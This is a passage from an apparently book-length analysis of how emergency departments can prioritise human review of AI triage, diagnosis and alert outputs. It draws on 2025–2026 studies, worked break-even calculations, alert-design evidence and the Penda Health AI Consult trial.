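With a lower threshold, staff catch more true cases but also deal with more false alarms. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) estimated both effects for triage software. The review covers 27 studies, four of which tested how well software predicted that adult emergency department patients would need critical care or deteriorate. The pooled area under the curve (AUC) was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. It describes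 the ranking of all patients, so a tool with a high AUC can still have many false alarms in its top ten.

Ashour and colleagues estimated the workload by taking studies that reported a tool's accuracy at a stated threshold and applying their results to 10,000 hypothetical ED visits. Compared with standard triage, triage with AI missed 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and wrongly escalated 45 to 120 more patients who were not critically ill. The low ends of the two ranges may not occur together, so there could be anywhere from about one to ten extra false escalations for each additional critically ill patient found.

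A department with 200 visits a day reaches 10,000 visits in 50 days. Its staff would recognize one more critically ill patient every one to four days, but would also make roughly one to two and a half extra false escalations a day. Most departments would probably accept that trade-off.

These figures come from a model, though, and nobody has observed them in a hospital. Where a study did not report how common critical illness was, Ashour and colleagues generally assumed a rate of 5% to 10%. They also assumed that every false escalation creates the same amount of work, but in a full department an escalated patient may take a monitored bed that someone else needs. Only one of the 14 prediction studies they assessed for bias had a low overall risk of it.

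Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *CRS-Triage* how the trade-off changes within a single triage model. They trained and tested the model on 418,100 adult visits in the MIMIC-IV-ED database and penalized it more for assigning too low an urgency (under-triage) than too high an urgency (over-triage).

| Penalty for under-triage, relative to over-triage | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|
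| Equal | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 2 times | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| 3 times | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| 5 times | 8.0% | 18.5% |

Making the penalty for under-triage three times the penalty for over-triage, instead of equal to it, prevented 34 under-triages per 1,000 patients but added 25 over-triages. Raising it again to five times prevented only 16 more under-triages and added another 34 over-triages, so each under-triage avoided in the second step came with about three times as many over-triages as in the first. The database treats the triage nurse's recorded level as correct, so some of the model's "errors" may be cases where the nurse was wrong.

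### What a check is worth

Checking more outputs helps patients only if the checks do more good than harm. Let *e* be the chance that an output is wrong, *H* the harm it would do if it stood, and *f* the chance that the reviewer fixes it. Let *s* be the chance that she spoils an output that was right, *C* the cost of that mistake, and *t* the minutes the check takes. Then

*value of a check per minute = [e × H × f − (1 − e) × s × C] ÷ t*

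If the two kinds of mistake do equal harm, a check breaks even when

*e = s ÷ (f + s)*

If a reviewer fixes half of the wrong outputs she checks and spoils 5% of the right ones, her checks help only when more than about 9% of outputs are wrong (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If 5% are wrong, she fixes 2.5 and spoils 4.75 for every 100 she checks, which would leave patients worse off than if she had not checked.

The physicians who oversaw Google's g-AMIE worsened the diagnosis in more notes than they improved it, so they seem to have been below break-even on diagnosis.

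The break-even point falls quickly as leaving a wrong output in place becomes more harmful than spoiling a right one. If it does five times as much harm, the same reviewer helps whenever more than 2% of outputs are wrong. The break-even point also falls if the reviewer makes fewer unnecessary changes. Someone who fixes 80% of errors and spoils only 1% of right outputs breaks even at an error rate of 1.2%, even when the harms are equal. A department might get closer to this by asking reviewers to change an output only when they can point to something in the source data that contradicts it.

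The table applies the formula to four outputs for Marian, using invented figures. Harm is measured on a scale where a severe bleed is 100. In this example, changing a correct output to a wrong one does as much harm as leaving a wrong one uncorrected.

| Output | Chance it is wrong | Harm | Fixed if wrong | Spoiled if right | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication lines in the draft note | 3% | 100 | 80% | 1% | 1 | 1.43 |
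| Triage level | 15% | 40 | 50% | 5% | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| Discharge leaflet | 30% | 1 | 90% | 1% | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| List of diagnoses | 20% | 30 | 30% | 10% | 5 | −0.12 |

If items were ranked only by their chance of error, the leaflet would come first and the medication lines last. The diagnoses matter a lot and are wrong fairly often, but this reviewer would spend five minutes on them and, on average, make them worse.

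*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) considers a person and a model who share a stream of cases, of which the person can take only a fixed fraction. It proves that overall accuracy is highest when the person takes the cases where her accuracy exceeds the model's by the most, which may not be the cases where the model is least certain. Suppose the model has a 55% chance of being right about one patient and the physician has a 50% chance, while for a second patient the model has an 80% chance and the physician 95%. The model is less certain about the first patient, but if the physician can take only one, overall accuracy is higher when she takes the second.

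Their rule subtracts a "shadow price" from each person's or model's expected accuracy, and this price is higher when their capacity is scarcer. In a busy department, a physician's shadow price is high, so she should see only cases where she would improve accuracy a lot. Those cases are hard to identify in practice. Wu and colleagues' learning method assumes that the right answer becomes known soon after each decision, but an ED often never learns what happened to a patient it sent home.

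### Ten checks among 216 outputs

The physician in the earlier example faced 216 outputs in a shift and could check ten. Suppose that 5% of the outputs are wrong (10.8 errors), and that she corrects 80% of the wrong outputs she checks but introduces errors into 5% of the correct ones she checks.

| How she chooses the ten | Wrong outputs among them | Fixed | Spoiled | Errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
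| At random | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| From a list on which 30% are wrong | 3 | 2.4 | 0.35 | 8.8 |
| From a perfect list | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2.8 |

If she checks outputs at random, she ends the shift with slightly more errors than if she had checked nothing. The 30% list makes her ten checks six times as productive, but most errors still reach patients. Even a perfect list leaves 2.8 errors, because there are more wrong outputs than checks and she misses a fifth of the wrong ones she checks.

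The 5% error rate is an assumption, and some software is wrong more often. In primary care, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports under-triage rates of 2% to 17% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. If 20% of the 216 outputs were wrong, random checks would fix 1.6 errors a shift. Ranking matters more when software is more accurate, because random checks then find fewer errors.

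A list on which 30% of the items are wrong seems achievable when errors are fairly common. When Qiang and colleagues' model held back the fifth of visits it was least confident about, under-triage fell from 9.6% across all visits to 4.7% among the rest, which implies that about 29% of the held-back visits were under-triaged, three times the overall rate. If only 5% of all items were wrong, the error rate on the list would have to be six times the overall rate to reach 30%. A list of ten draws on only the top 5% of the ranking, where errors should be more common than in the top fifth, but nobody seems to have tested such a short list in an ED.

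### Removing items before ranking them

A hospital can also make each check more likely to find an error by first removing outputs that don't need review. Suppose half of the 216 outputs are repeats, such as sepsis scores that have not changed since the last calculation, and removing them removes none of the errors. The error rate among the remaining 108 is then 10%. Ten random checks fix 0.8 errors on average instead of 0.4, and even the weaker reviewer, who needed an error rate above 9%, does slightly more good than harm.

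Drug-allergy alerts are an obvious place to start. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) covers all 101,492 such alerts that prescribers received in 2023 in the ED and on the wards of a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record. The rest concerned a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy.

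In 70% of alerts, the hospital had already given the patient the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52% it had done so after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts.

The lower figure is safer. If a patient received a drug only before the allergy entry, a reaction to that dose may be the reason for the entry, and an alert about it could be the most important one of the day. A dose after the entry is better evidence that the patient tolerates the drug, but Masud and colleagues inferred tolerance from the dose itself and did not check what happened to patients afterward. A careful rule would drop an alert only if the patient received the drug after the entry, nobody recorded a reaction after that dose, and the original reaction was not life-threatening.

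At 52%, the hospital would have about 145 fewer alerts a day. If prescribers close each one in five seconds, that saves only 12 minutes a day across the hospital. The larger benefit may be that the remaining alerts are more often right, which gives prescribers a reason to read them.

### Ranking by the software's own uncertainty

For the items that remain, the simplest approach is to ask the software how sure it is, but language models' answers are hard to rank. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, tested this with a small language model that a hospital could run on its own computers. The model took histories, ordered tests and made diagnoses in 551 simulated consultations, built from real records of seven common acute conditions, and its diagnoses were right in 84% of them.

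The model gave a confidence of 1.0 or 0.95 for more than 60% of the patients. A hospital that wanted clinicians to check the least certain half would have to choose some of those patients at random from a large group with the same score.

Qiu and colleagues compared three other signals by accepting the better-scoring half of the diagnoses without review and counting how many were right. When they scored each diagnosis by the probabilities the model assigned to its words, 89.8% were right, only a modest gain over accepting everything. When they ran each consultation five times and ranked the patients by how well the answers agreed, 98.9% were right, but this takes five times as much computing.

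Their own method matched that result with a single run. They hid the model's diagnosis and reasoning, then had the same model rate on a five-level scale whether the history, examination and test results were enough to support a diagnosis. Hiding the diagnosis probably matters, because a model given a plausible argument for its answer may rate the argument instead of the evidence.

With this ranking, the half that went to clinicians contained 85 of the 88 errors, so about 31% of the diagnoses they checked would have been wrong. But ED staff can check far fewer than half of all diagnoses. These were also common conditions, and the method did much worse on cases from many specialties, where only 55% of the accepted half were right. Larger models raised this to as much as 86%, still below the 95% that Qiu and colleagues required.

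### Ranking by track record

A hospital can also rank outputs by how often staff have had to correct similar ones. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, using cancer records that were reviewed without time pressure. The task was to decide whether each change of drugs began a new "line" of treatment for 136 patients with multiple myeloma. Clinicians had already settled every case, so the researchers could simulate reviewing only some of them.

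The method sorts the model's decisions into types and estimates the chance of error for each type as

*chance of error = (number overturned + 4 × starting estimate) ÷ (number checked + 4)*

If the starting estimate of the overturn rate is 10% and clinicians overturn three of the first six decisions they check, the estimate rises to 34%. If they overturn 30 of 60, it rises to 47.5%, and the starting estimate has little effect. Reviewers next check the decisions with the highest estimated overturn rates.

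Oni and colleagues counted how many patients staff would need to review to leave no more than 5% of all patients with an error. The other columns, calculated from their accuracy figures, show how many patients in 100 still had an error after 14 and 28 reviews.

| How reviewers chose patients | Share reviewed to reach 5% | Errors left after 14 reviews | Errors left after 28 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
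| At random | 81.9% | 27 | 22 |
| By the model's stated confidence | 62.2% | 23 | 16 |
| By track record | 44.6% | 20 | 11 |
| Perfect choice | 29.8% | 17 | 5 |

Choosing items by track record achieved about two-thirds of the gain over random review that a perfect choice would have achieved. Choosing by the model's stated confidence worked less well because the model rated its confidence at least 8 out of 10 for 96% of its decisions, so this ranking mostly picked out patients with long histories.

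Choosing items by track record worked because the errors clustered in certain types of decision. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of all decisions but 5% of the errors, whereas changes involving a transplant made up 9% of decisions and 34% of errors. Errors in ED software may well cluster too, for example in draft notes for patients who take many drugs, but a department would have to record corrections by type to find out. The simulation also treated the clinicians' answers as always right, so review could never introduce an error. About three in ten patients had an error at the start, which gave the method plenty of examples to learn from, and it would learn slowly if errors were rare.

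### Disagreement between models

Disagreement between runs is useful because it requires no record of past errors. Qiu and colleagues describe a patient with gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder whose ultrasound was ambiguous. In the first of five runs, the model diagnosed biliary colic, a milder condition, but it gave the correct diagnosis in the other four. The evidence was plentiful, so the sufficiency score was high and the wrong diagnosis would have gone through unchecked, whereas comparing the five runs would have exposed it.

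In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) propose a hierarchy in which cheap models screen everything, a stronger model re-examines whatever they flag, and people review only what is high-risk or still unresolved. They warn that sending a mid-grade model's flags straight to people would overwhelm the reviewers with false alarms.

Suppose a cheap model flags 60 of the 216 outputs, including 9 of the wrong ones. A stronger model then dismisses 40 of the 51 false flags and, mistakenly, one of the 9 true ones. That leaves 19 outputs, of which 8 (42%) are wrong, so a physician who checked ten of them would find about four errors. These figures are invented, and Zabolotnii and colleagues don't report a trial of their proposal, but the approach takes advantage of how cheap model time has become compared with a physician's. Its weakness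 is that no person will see the true flag the stronger model dismissed.

### Severity and reversibility

Zabolotnii and colleagues also recommend concentrating verification on findings where an error would do the most clinical harm, which means ranking by *e × H* instead of *e* alone. But *H* should be the harm that remains after other staff have done their usual work. A radiologist was going to read Marian's head scan regardless of what the software flagged, so an ED physician who also checked the flag would add little. Checking her note against her pill bottles would add more, because nobody was going to do that later.

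Some errors also become harder to undo as time passes. A nurse can correct a triage level ten minutes later with little harm done, provided the patient is still in the waiting room and somebody looks again. Once a patient has swallowed a drug or gone home, correcting the error may help very little. An output about an irreversible step should therefore rank higher, and it has to reach the top of the list before the step happens. The best time for Marian to check the antibiotic order is before the nurse gives the first dose, even if a riskier output appears an hour later.

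However, severity alone is a poor guide. Almost any output in an ED could contribute to a death in some circumstances, and if staff label everything critical, the ranking depends on how ties are broken. Ranking by severity also puts severe errors that almost never occur ahead of moderate ones that occur daily. On the scale used above, a one-in-10,000 chance of a harm of 100 gives an expected harm of 0.01, compared with 6 for a 15% chance of a harm of 40.

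### When items have to wait for a reviewer

Each item the software sends to a physician delays the items behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models this as a queue. A language model answers each question with some level of confidence, and a system either accepts the answer or sends it to an expert with limited time. The best policy sends an answer to the expert only when the expected harm from an error exceeds the burden of review, including the delay it causes. The cutoff therefore depends on how many items are already waiting.

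A simple version shows the effect. If *b* items are waiting and the reviewer finishes *m* items a minute, a new item will take about (*b* + 1) ÷ *m* minutes. If each minute of delay costs *d*, review is worthwhile when

*e × H > d × (b + 1) ÷ m*

Suppose an error does 100 times as much harm as a minute's delay, and a review takes two minutes. The system should send an output for review if its chance of being wrong is above 2% when no other items are waiting, or above 10% when four are. The cutoff in Saketos and colleagues' full model also accounts for the delay to items that have not yet arrived.

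Tests of the idea used mathematics problems and medical exam questions. On the medical questions, allowing for the queue made no difference when the expert could clear each item before the next one came. When the expert was slower, a system that ignored the queue did much worse. The finding is relevant to any ED that sends flagged items to one physician or pharmacist. But the model assumes that experts are always right, so it overstates the value of review for outputs where the software is more accurate than the expert.

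### Confident errors and missing data

All the rankings based on uncertainty put errors the software made with high confidence at the bottom of the list, so reviewers are likely to miss them. With Qiang and colleagues' triage model, holding back the least certain fifth of visits would have given nurses a chance to correct about 58 under-triaged cases per 1,000 arrivals. Another 38 or so per 1,000 would have gone unreviewed because they were among the visits the model was confident enough to decide, 4.7% of which were under-triaged.

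Accuracy figures can hide such misses. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports a test on images of the digestive tract whose resolution differed from that of the training images. Among the quarter of images about which the software was most confident, it was right 85% of the time but recognized only 61% of the abnormal ones. Most of the gain from selecting confident cases came from correctly identified normal images. A more useful measure for an ED is the number of missed events per 1,000 patients whom staff leave to the software, a measure that *CURA* (2026) uses for clinical risk models.

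Missing information produces confident errors because the software's confidence doesn't account for what the record lacks. Qiu and colleagues had their model classify the cancers of 181 liver cancer patients as one of two types. Among the half of its answers that were accepted, 98.9% were right with complete records, but only 84.6% were right without any imaging. Running the model five times did not solve the problem. Several patients consistently received the wrong diagnosis because every run lacked the same information.

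Ranking also failed here because it compares patients only with one another. Even if missing imaging lowered everybody's sufficiency score, half of the patients would still have been in the better half. A minimum score would help, and so would a rule that puts an output on the short list whenever an essential input is missing, however confident the software is. For Marian's note, the trigger might be that nobody has confirmed her medications during this visit.

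Qiang and colleagues' model counts how many vital signs and other fields are present, giving more weight to the important ones. It also compares a prediction based on these fields with one based on the written complaint. When the researchers removed the allowance for missing or poor data, the penalty score for triage errors among the accepted 80% of visits rose by 0.041 from 0.208. Removing the comparison raised it by 0.023. To test whether the comparison detected conflicts, the researchers swapped a patient's complaint for one from a patient of different urgency. The disagreement score usually rose, and it distinguished swapped records from genuine ones with an AUC of 0.82.

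Software may also be used on patients or equipment unlike those in its training data. The sepsis model in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* makes no prediction when a patient's data differ too much from its training data. Such safeguards are sensible but may only partly work. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, software accepted 32% of skin images from familiar sources and was right on 97.9% of them. It accepted only 11.5% of images from another kind of device, but its accuracy on those still fell to 93.0%.

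### Random audit slots

A department that checks only the outputs its software flags as uncertain will never discover errors in the rest, and confidence in the software may even grow over time. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system gets evidence of whether an answer was right only when an expert reviews it. If the first few outputs of some type happen to be correct, the system may start accepting all outputs of that type, and then it gets no further evidence that could change its estimate.

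As a remedy, Saketos and colleagues have the system assume, for each level of confidence, the lowest accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the reviews so far. In a run of 50,000 questions, three correct answers out of three would give a lower limit of only about 1%, and 200 out of 200 would give about 94%. The system therefore keeps sending new types of output to the expert until the expert has reviewed many of them. This works well as long as the software and the patients stay the same, which Saketos and colleagues assume. But if an update makes a type of output worse after the system has accepted it as reliable, the system may not detect the change.

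Random audits can detect such changes. A department would reserve one of the ten checks for an output chosen at random from those not on the list. With the 30% list, an ordinary check fixes 0.24 errors per shift and a random one about 0.03, so the department would fix about one fewer error every five shifts. In return, it would get an unbiased estimate of how often the unlisted outputs are wrong.

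If reviewers check 200 randomly chosen decisions and the true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *e*)^200. That chance falls to 5% when *e* is 1.5%, so after 200 checks with no errors found, the department can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a quick approximation of this limit. One error in 200 would raise the limit to about 2.4%. If reviewers notice only 80% of errors, the limit after 200 checks with no errors found is nearer 1.9%.

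If ten physicians work each day, one audit per physician per shift yields 200 audits in 20 days. But at an error rate of 1.5%, about three of 216 outputs would still be wrong. Reviewers would need about 3,000 audits without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Qiu and colleagues had the same difficulty when they required statistical proof of accuracy before letting any diagnosis skip review. With 300 test cases, they could usually prove 95% accuracy for the accepted half of the seven acute conditions. When they raised the standard to 98%, the proof failed in 85.5% of their trials, although the observed accuracy was 98.9%.

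An overall limit can also hide a bad program. If only ten of the 200 audited outputs were draft notes, finding no errors in those ten shows only that fewer than about 26% of notes are wrong. A department that worries most about false medication lines should draw more of its random audits from notes and calculate a separate limit for them.

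## How the list is shown

Once a department has chosen its ten items, it has to decide how to show them to a physician. The false line in Marian's note could appear in a box that blocks the screen, as a colored mark beside the note, or in a list that the physician opens when she has time. The hospital also has to decide when the item appears, how much explanation to include, and whether the physician must respond.

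### Interrupting or waiting

An interruptive prompt blocks the screen until the clinician answers it, while a passive one is visible only if she looks. Interrupting her makes her more likely to notice the item, but it takes time from her other work and doesn't guarantee that she reads it. The junior doctors in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described missing some alerts completely and reading others superficially.

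Hussain and colleagues compared how often prescribers accepted different kinds of medication alert, counting an alert as accepted only if the prescription changed. Prescribers accepted 38.7% of the advice in pop-ups and 61.6% of the advice delivered in other ways. Only seven of the 22 studies in the comparison tested anything other than pop-ups. A pharmacist received the alert in four of them, the advice came by fax or mail in two, and the prescriber had to start the check in one. None tested a quiet message that appears on the screen automatically. The comparison is therefore better evidence for having a colleague deliver the advice than for any screen design.

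The measured acceptance rate also depends on how researchers count. Three studies measured acceptance both by the buttons prescribers clicked in the alert box and by later changes in the patient's record. The rates were 18%, 26% and 40% by clicks, and 47%, 41% and 66% by records. Some prescribers evidently close the box and then fix the order, although some of them would have changed it without the alert.

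### Before or after the decision

The most relevant evidence on timing comes from *The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making*, a review of 83 ED studies by Born, Schwarz and colleagues. They divided systems into active ones, which present information automatically, and passive ones, which the physician has to consult. They also recorded whether the information came before or after the physician had a working diagnosis. The table shows how many of the measured outcomes improved as intended.

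| When the information came | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Before a working diagnosis | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| After a working diagnosis | 35 of 40 (87%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Throughout the visit | – | 22 of 25 (88%) |

Born and colleagues attribute the pattern to information overload. A physician meeting a new patient already has more information than she can handle, and an alert adds to it. She will still open a guideline if she is unsure. Once she has a diagnosis, she can take in a warning but sees no reason to look anything up.

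The explanation is plausible, but the two rows also measure different things. Nine of the 14 failures among early active prompts concerned deaths, length of stay or hospital admissions, which are hard for any prompt to change. On the other outcomes, such as whether physicians took the recommended steps, early active prompts succeeded in six of 11. Researchers mostly judged the later prompts by whether physicians changed an order. The later prompts' task was also easier, since a fixed rule can check an order for a scan more reliably than software can recognize sepsis from an incomplete record. Born and colleagues gave weak and strong studies equal weight, and the passive figures are based on few outcomes.

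Their comparison of the early active prompts with one another may be more useful. Three of the prompts that improved adherence to guidelines asked for a single action, such as taking a blood culture or measuring lactate (a sign of poor blood flow). The unsuccessful ones asked for several tests, scans or consultations at once. A department could apply this by giving each item on its short list one thing to check.

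### Information or a recommendation

A prompt can present the facts and leave the conclusion to the physician, or it can tell her what to do. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two under time pressure. In the study, 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other providers from six American health systems each worked through 12 simulated cases of injured children. For each case, they heard a recording of about 90 seconds that gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. They had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide what the child needed, including whether to give blood or call for neurosurgery.

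For three cases, they had no AI support. For another three, a display collected the findings as the recorded voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. For the remaining six, the display also showed risk estimates and recommendations when the recording ended. The researchers had deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

With information and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times the odds without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, they were 1.26 times the odds without AI, not a significant improvement (0.79 to 1.98). The difference between the two displays was also not significant. Neither display slowed participants.

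The recommendations seem to explain little of the difference, because participants seldom acted on them. In 134 of the 408 decisions in those six cases, participants had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. After seeing one, they changed 16 answers from wrong to right and about five from right to wrong, a net gain of less than three percentage points. Answers participants chose while the voice was still speaking were right 64% of the time in these cases, compared with 55% with information alone. The two displays were identical up to that point, so chance probably accounts for part of the apparent benefit.

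The experiment is more informative about timing. Participants gave about half of their first answers after the ambulance report and the first vital signs, before they had heard the examination findings. Software that waits for all the findings will give better advice, but many physicians will already have decided. Earlier advice can affect the decision but is more likely to be wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues also cite an experiment in which non-experts under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the advice first. Having staff decide first may suit triage but take too long when a patient is bleeding.

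Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even if it was wrong, because it made them stop and think. But a surgical resident worried that they would be afraid to go against the software in a real case.

### Stating the reason

Before the experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues asked 19 physicians what they would want to see with AI advice on a blood transfusion. Fifteen wanted the patient information the software had used, and only three wanted to know how well the model performed. Patient information is also useful on a short list meant for quick checks. A physician can check "Note says warfarin stopped; pharmacy dispensed it 12 days ago" in a few seconds because it includes the source data, but would have to search for that data if the item read only "Possible medication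 error, 87% confidence."

Explanations in general have worked less well, as the experiments with heatmaps and citations showed, and they take time to read. In one ED study that Born and colleagues reviewed, a summary highlighting the most critical information improved physicians' decisions but slowed them down. A one-line reason with a link to the record seems a sensible compromise, though none of these studies tested that format.

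### Tiers of severity

A tiered system reserves its most intrusive display for the most serious warnings. Suppose a physician gets 18 drug alerts in a shift and one or two are relevant, in line with the rate of about 7% in Park and colleagues' sample from Seoul. If the software puts four alerts in the top tier and one of them is relevant, it interrupts her four times instead of 18, and a quarter of the interruptions are worthwhile. But if the severity labels are unrelated to relevance, the top tier will include a relevant alert on only about three shifts in ten. She may never look at the relevant alerts in the lower tiers.

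The evidence on tiers is mixed. Hussain and colleagues cite a study in which tiering drug-interaction alerts increased compliance. Across their whole review, however, tiering did not appear to raise acceptance, and neither did shortcuts (such as a button that reduces the dose) or requiring a reason for an override. There were too few comparable studies for a proper analysis, so they judged this only from a plot of the acceptance rates. Tiering may well work only where the tiers are accurate, which an average would not show.

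### Demanding a response

Hospitals can require responses ranging from clicking "OK" to entering a reason or repeating a check. A click shows only that somebody closed the box, so Hussain and colleagues did not count it as acceptance. An entered reason is not much more reliable. In a study they cite, when prescribers overrode an alert by promising to monitor the patient, there was evidence that they did so in only 36% of cases.

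A required response can work if it makes the clinician do the check itself. Born and colleagues describe a prompt that made ED staff verify the patient's identity again when placing an order, which reduced orders for the wrong patient. Answering the prompt completed the check and could be done in seconds. Nobody can confirm a medication history that quickly, so a mandatory checkbox for it might mostly produce false confirmations.

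### Hard stops

The most forceful design is a hard stop, which blocks an order until a condition is met. The best-known trial of one took place in two Philadelphia hospitals and involved inpatients, not ED patients. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues published the trial in 2010, and *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes it. The trial dealt with the same kind of danger as Marian's drug order. Some clinicians kept prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, even though pharmacists phoned to warn them about bleeding.

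From August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to the phone calls or to a new alert. The alert blocked the second drug, with a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". It was "nearly" a hard stop because clinicians could get around it by calling the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They entered that reason only seven times.

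The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not order the blocked drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%). In the other group, it happened on 20 of the 148 occasions (13.5%) when the alert would have appeared. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

The alert also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. These four made up about 8% of the 52 patients whose orders triggered the alert. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board considered the risk serious enough to end the trial. According to Penn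 Medicine, the trial ended after six months. The board had at first questioned whether denying the alert to the control group was ethical.

Nobody knows whether the alert did more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar point out that finding out would require examining the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled. But the trial shows that a prompt can be very effective at changing orders and still be unsafe.

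Strom concluded in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that hospitals should use such alerts very sparingly, where there is no alternative. His example was blocking isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Hardly any pregnant patient needs isotretinoin urgently, so blocking it delays almost no important treatment. Most patients like Marian can take another antibiotic, but one with a resistant infection may need the dangerous one that night, and the software may be unable to identify that patient.

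EDs have had trouble with hard stops too. Born and colleagues describe one that appeared when clinicians tried to discharge a patient without reviewing all the laboratory results. The number of results arriving after discharge rose once the hospital introduced it. Even a softer alert can do harm if the rule behind it is wrong for some patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery. Surgical infections rose after it was introduced.

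### AI Consult

AI Consult combines several of these design choices, and researchers have tested it on a large scale, though not in an ED. Clinicians use it at Penda Health, a network of primary and urgent care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of them are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and treat patients of all ages. The software checks their work, and they decide whether its objections are right.

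Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that in the first version of Penda's tool, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. Clinicians asked in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored correct advice.

The second version runs automatically whenever the clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. OpenAI's GPT-4o model reads the record so far and returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns and appears as a check mark. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a serious problem and is the only color that interrupts her. It appears as a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still leave her decision unchanged.

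Penda had to adjust many details. At first it considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Without a green mark, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Penda kept the red alert for missing vital signs but relaxed the rule for incomplete histories, which was producing too many pop-ups. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check of a half-written note and produce another red alert.

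### The 2025 study

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians between January and April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics. A group of 108 physicians read the records from a sample of 5,666 visits and judged whether there was a clinically meaningful error, without knowing whether the clinician had used AI Consult or not had access to it.

In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%), 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) and 32% fewer errors in taking the history. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and about 49% with it.

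Clinicians did not respond much to the red alerts at first. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last check in at least one category was still red when the visit ended. The software also ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could compare the two groups. Early on, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups. Clinicians with access had to acknowledge the pop-ups but mostly left the problems in place, if they saw the alerts at all.

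Penda found several causes. Replies had become slow because so many checks were running at once, so engineers cut the average reply time to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medication, so managers coached them to write during the visit. Each clinic appointed a respected colleague to explain the tool, and staff discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Penda also sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and their rank among their peers, which surprised many of them.

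The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 13% in the main period. The same screen design therefore gave quite different results depending on what else the organization did. The organization introduced faster replies, better instructions to the model and coaching close together, so the study can't show which change mattered most. The clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates also got worse again toward the end, so coaching did not reach everyone.

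Clinicians may also have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check in at least one category came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool and hardly changed in the group without it. However, some clinicians may have learned what to write to avoid red alerts. The colors for treatment corresponded to the raters' judgments. Raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended red, 54% of those that ended yellow and even 34% of those that ended green. For the choice of tests, the colors had no relation to the raters' judgments.

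Another reason for caution is that OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Also, when two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there was an error only slightly more often than chance would predict (0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement should hide a real difference more often than it creates a false one. But the raters saw only the records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better.

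The checks also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. If an ED physician with 18 patients spent an extra 3.4 minutes on each, the checks would take about an hour a shift, or four times the spare time in the earlier worked example.

### The randomized trial

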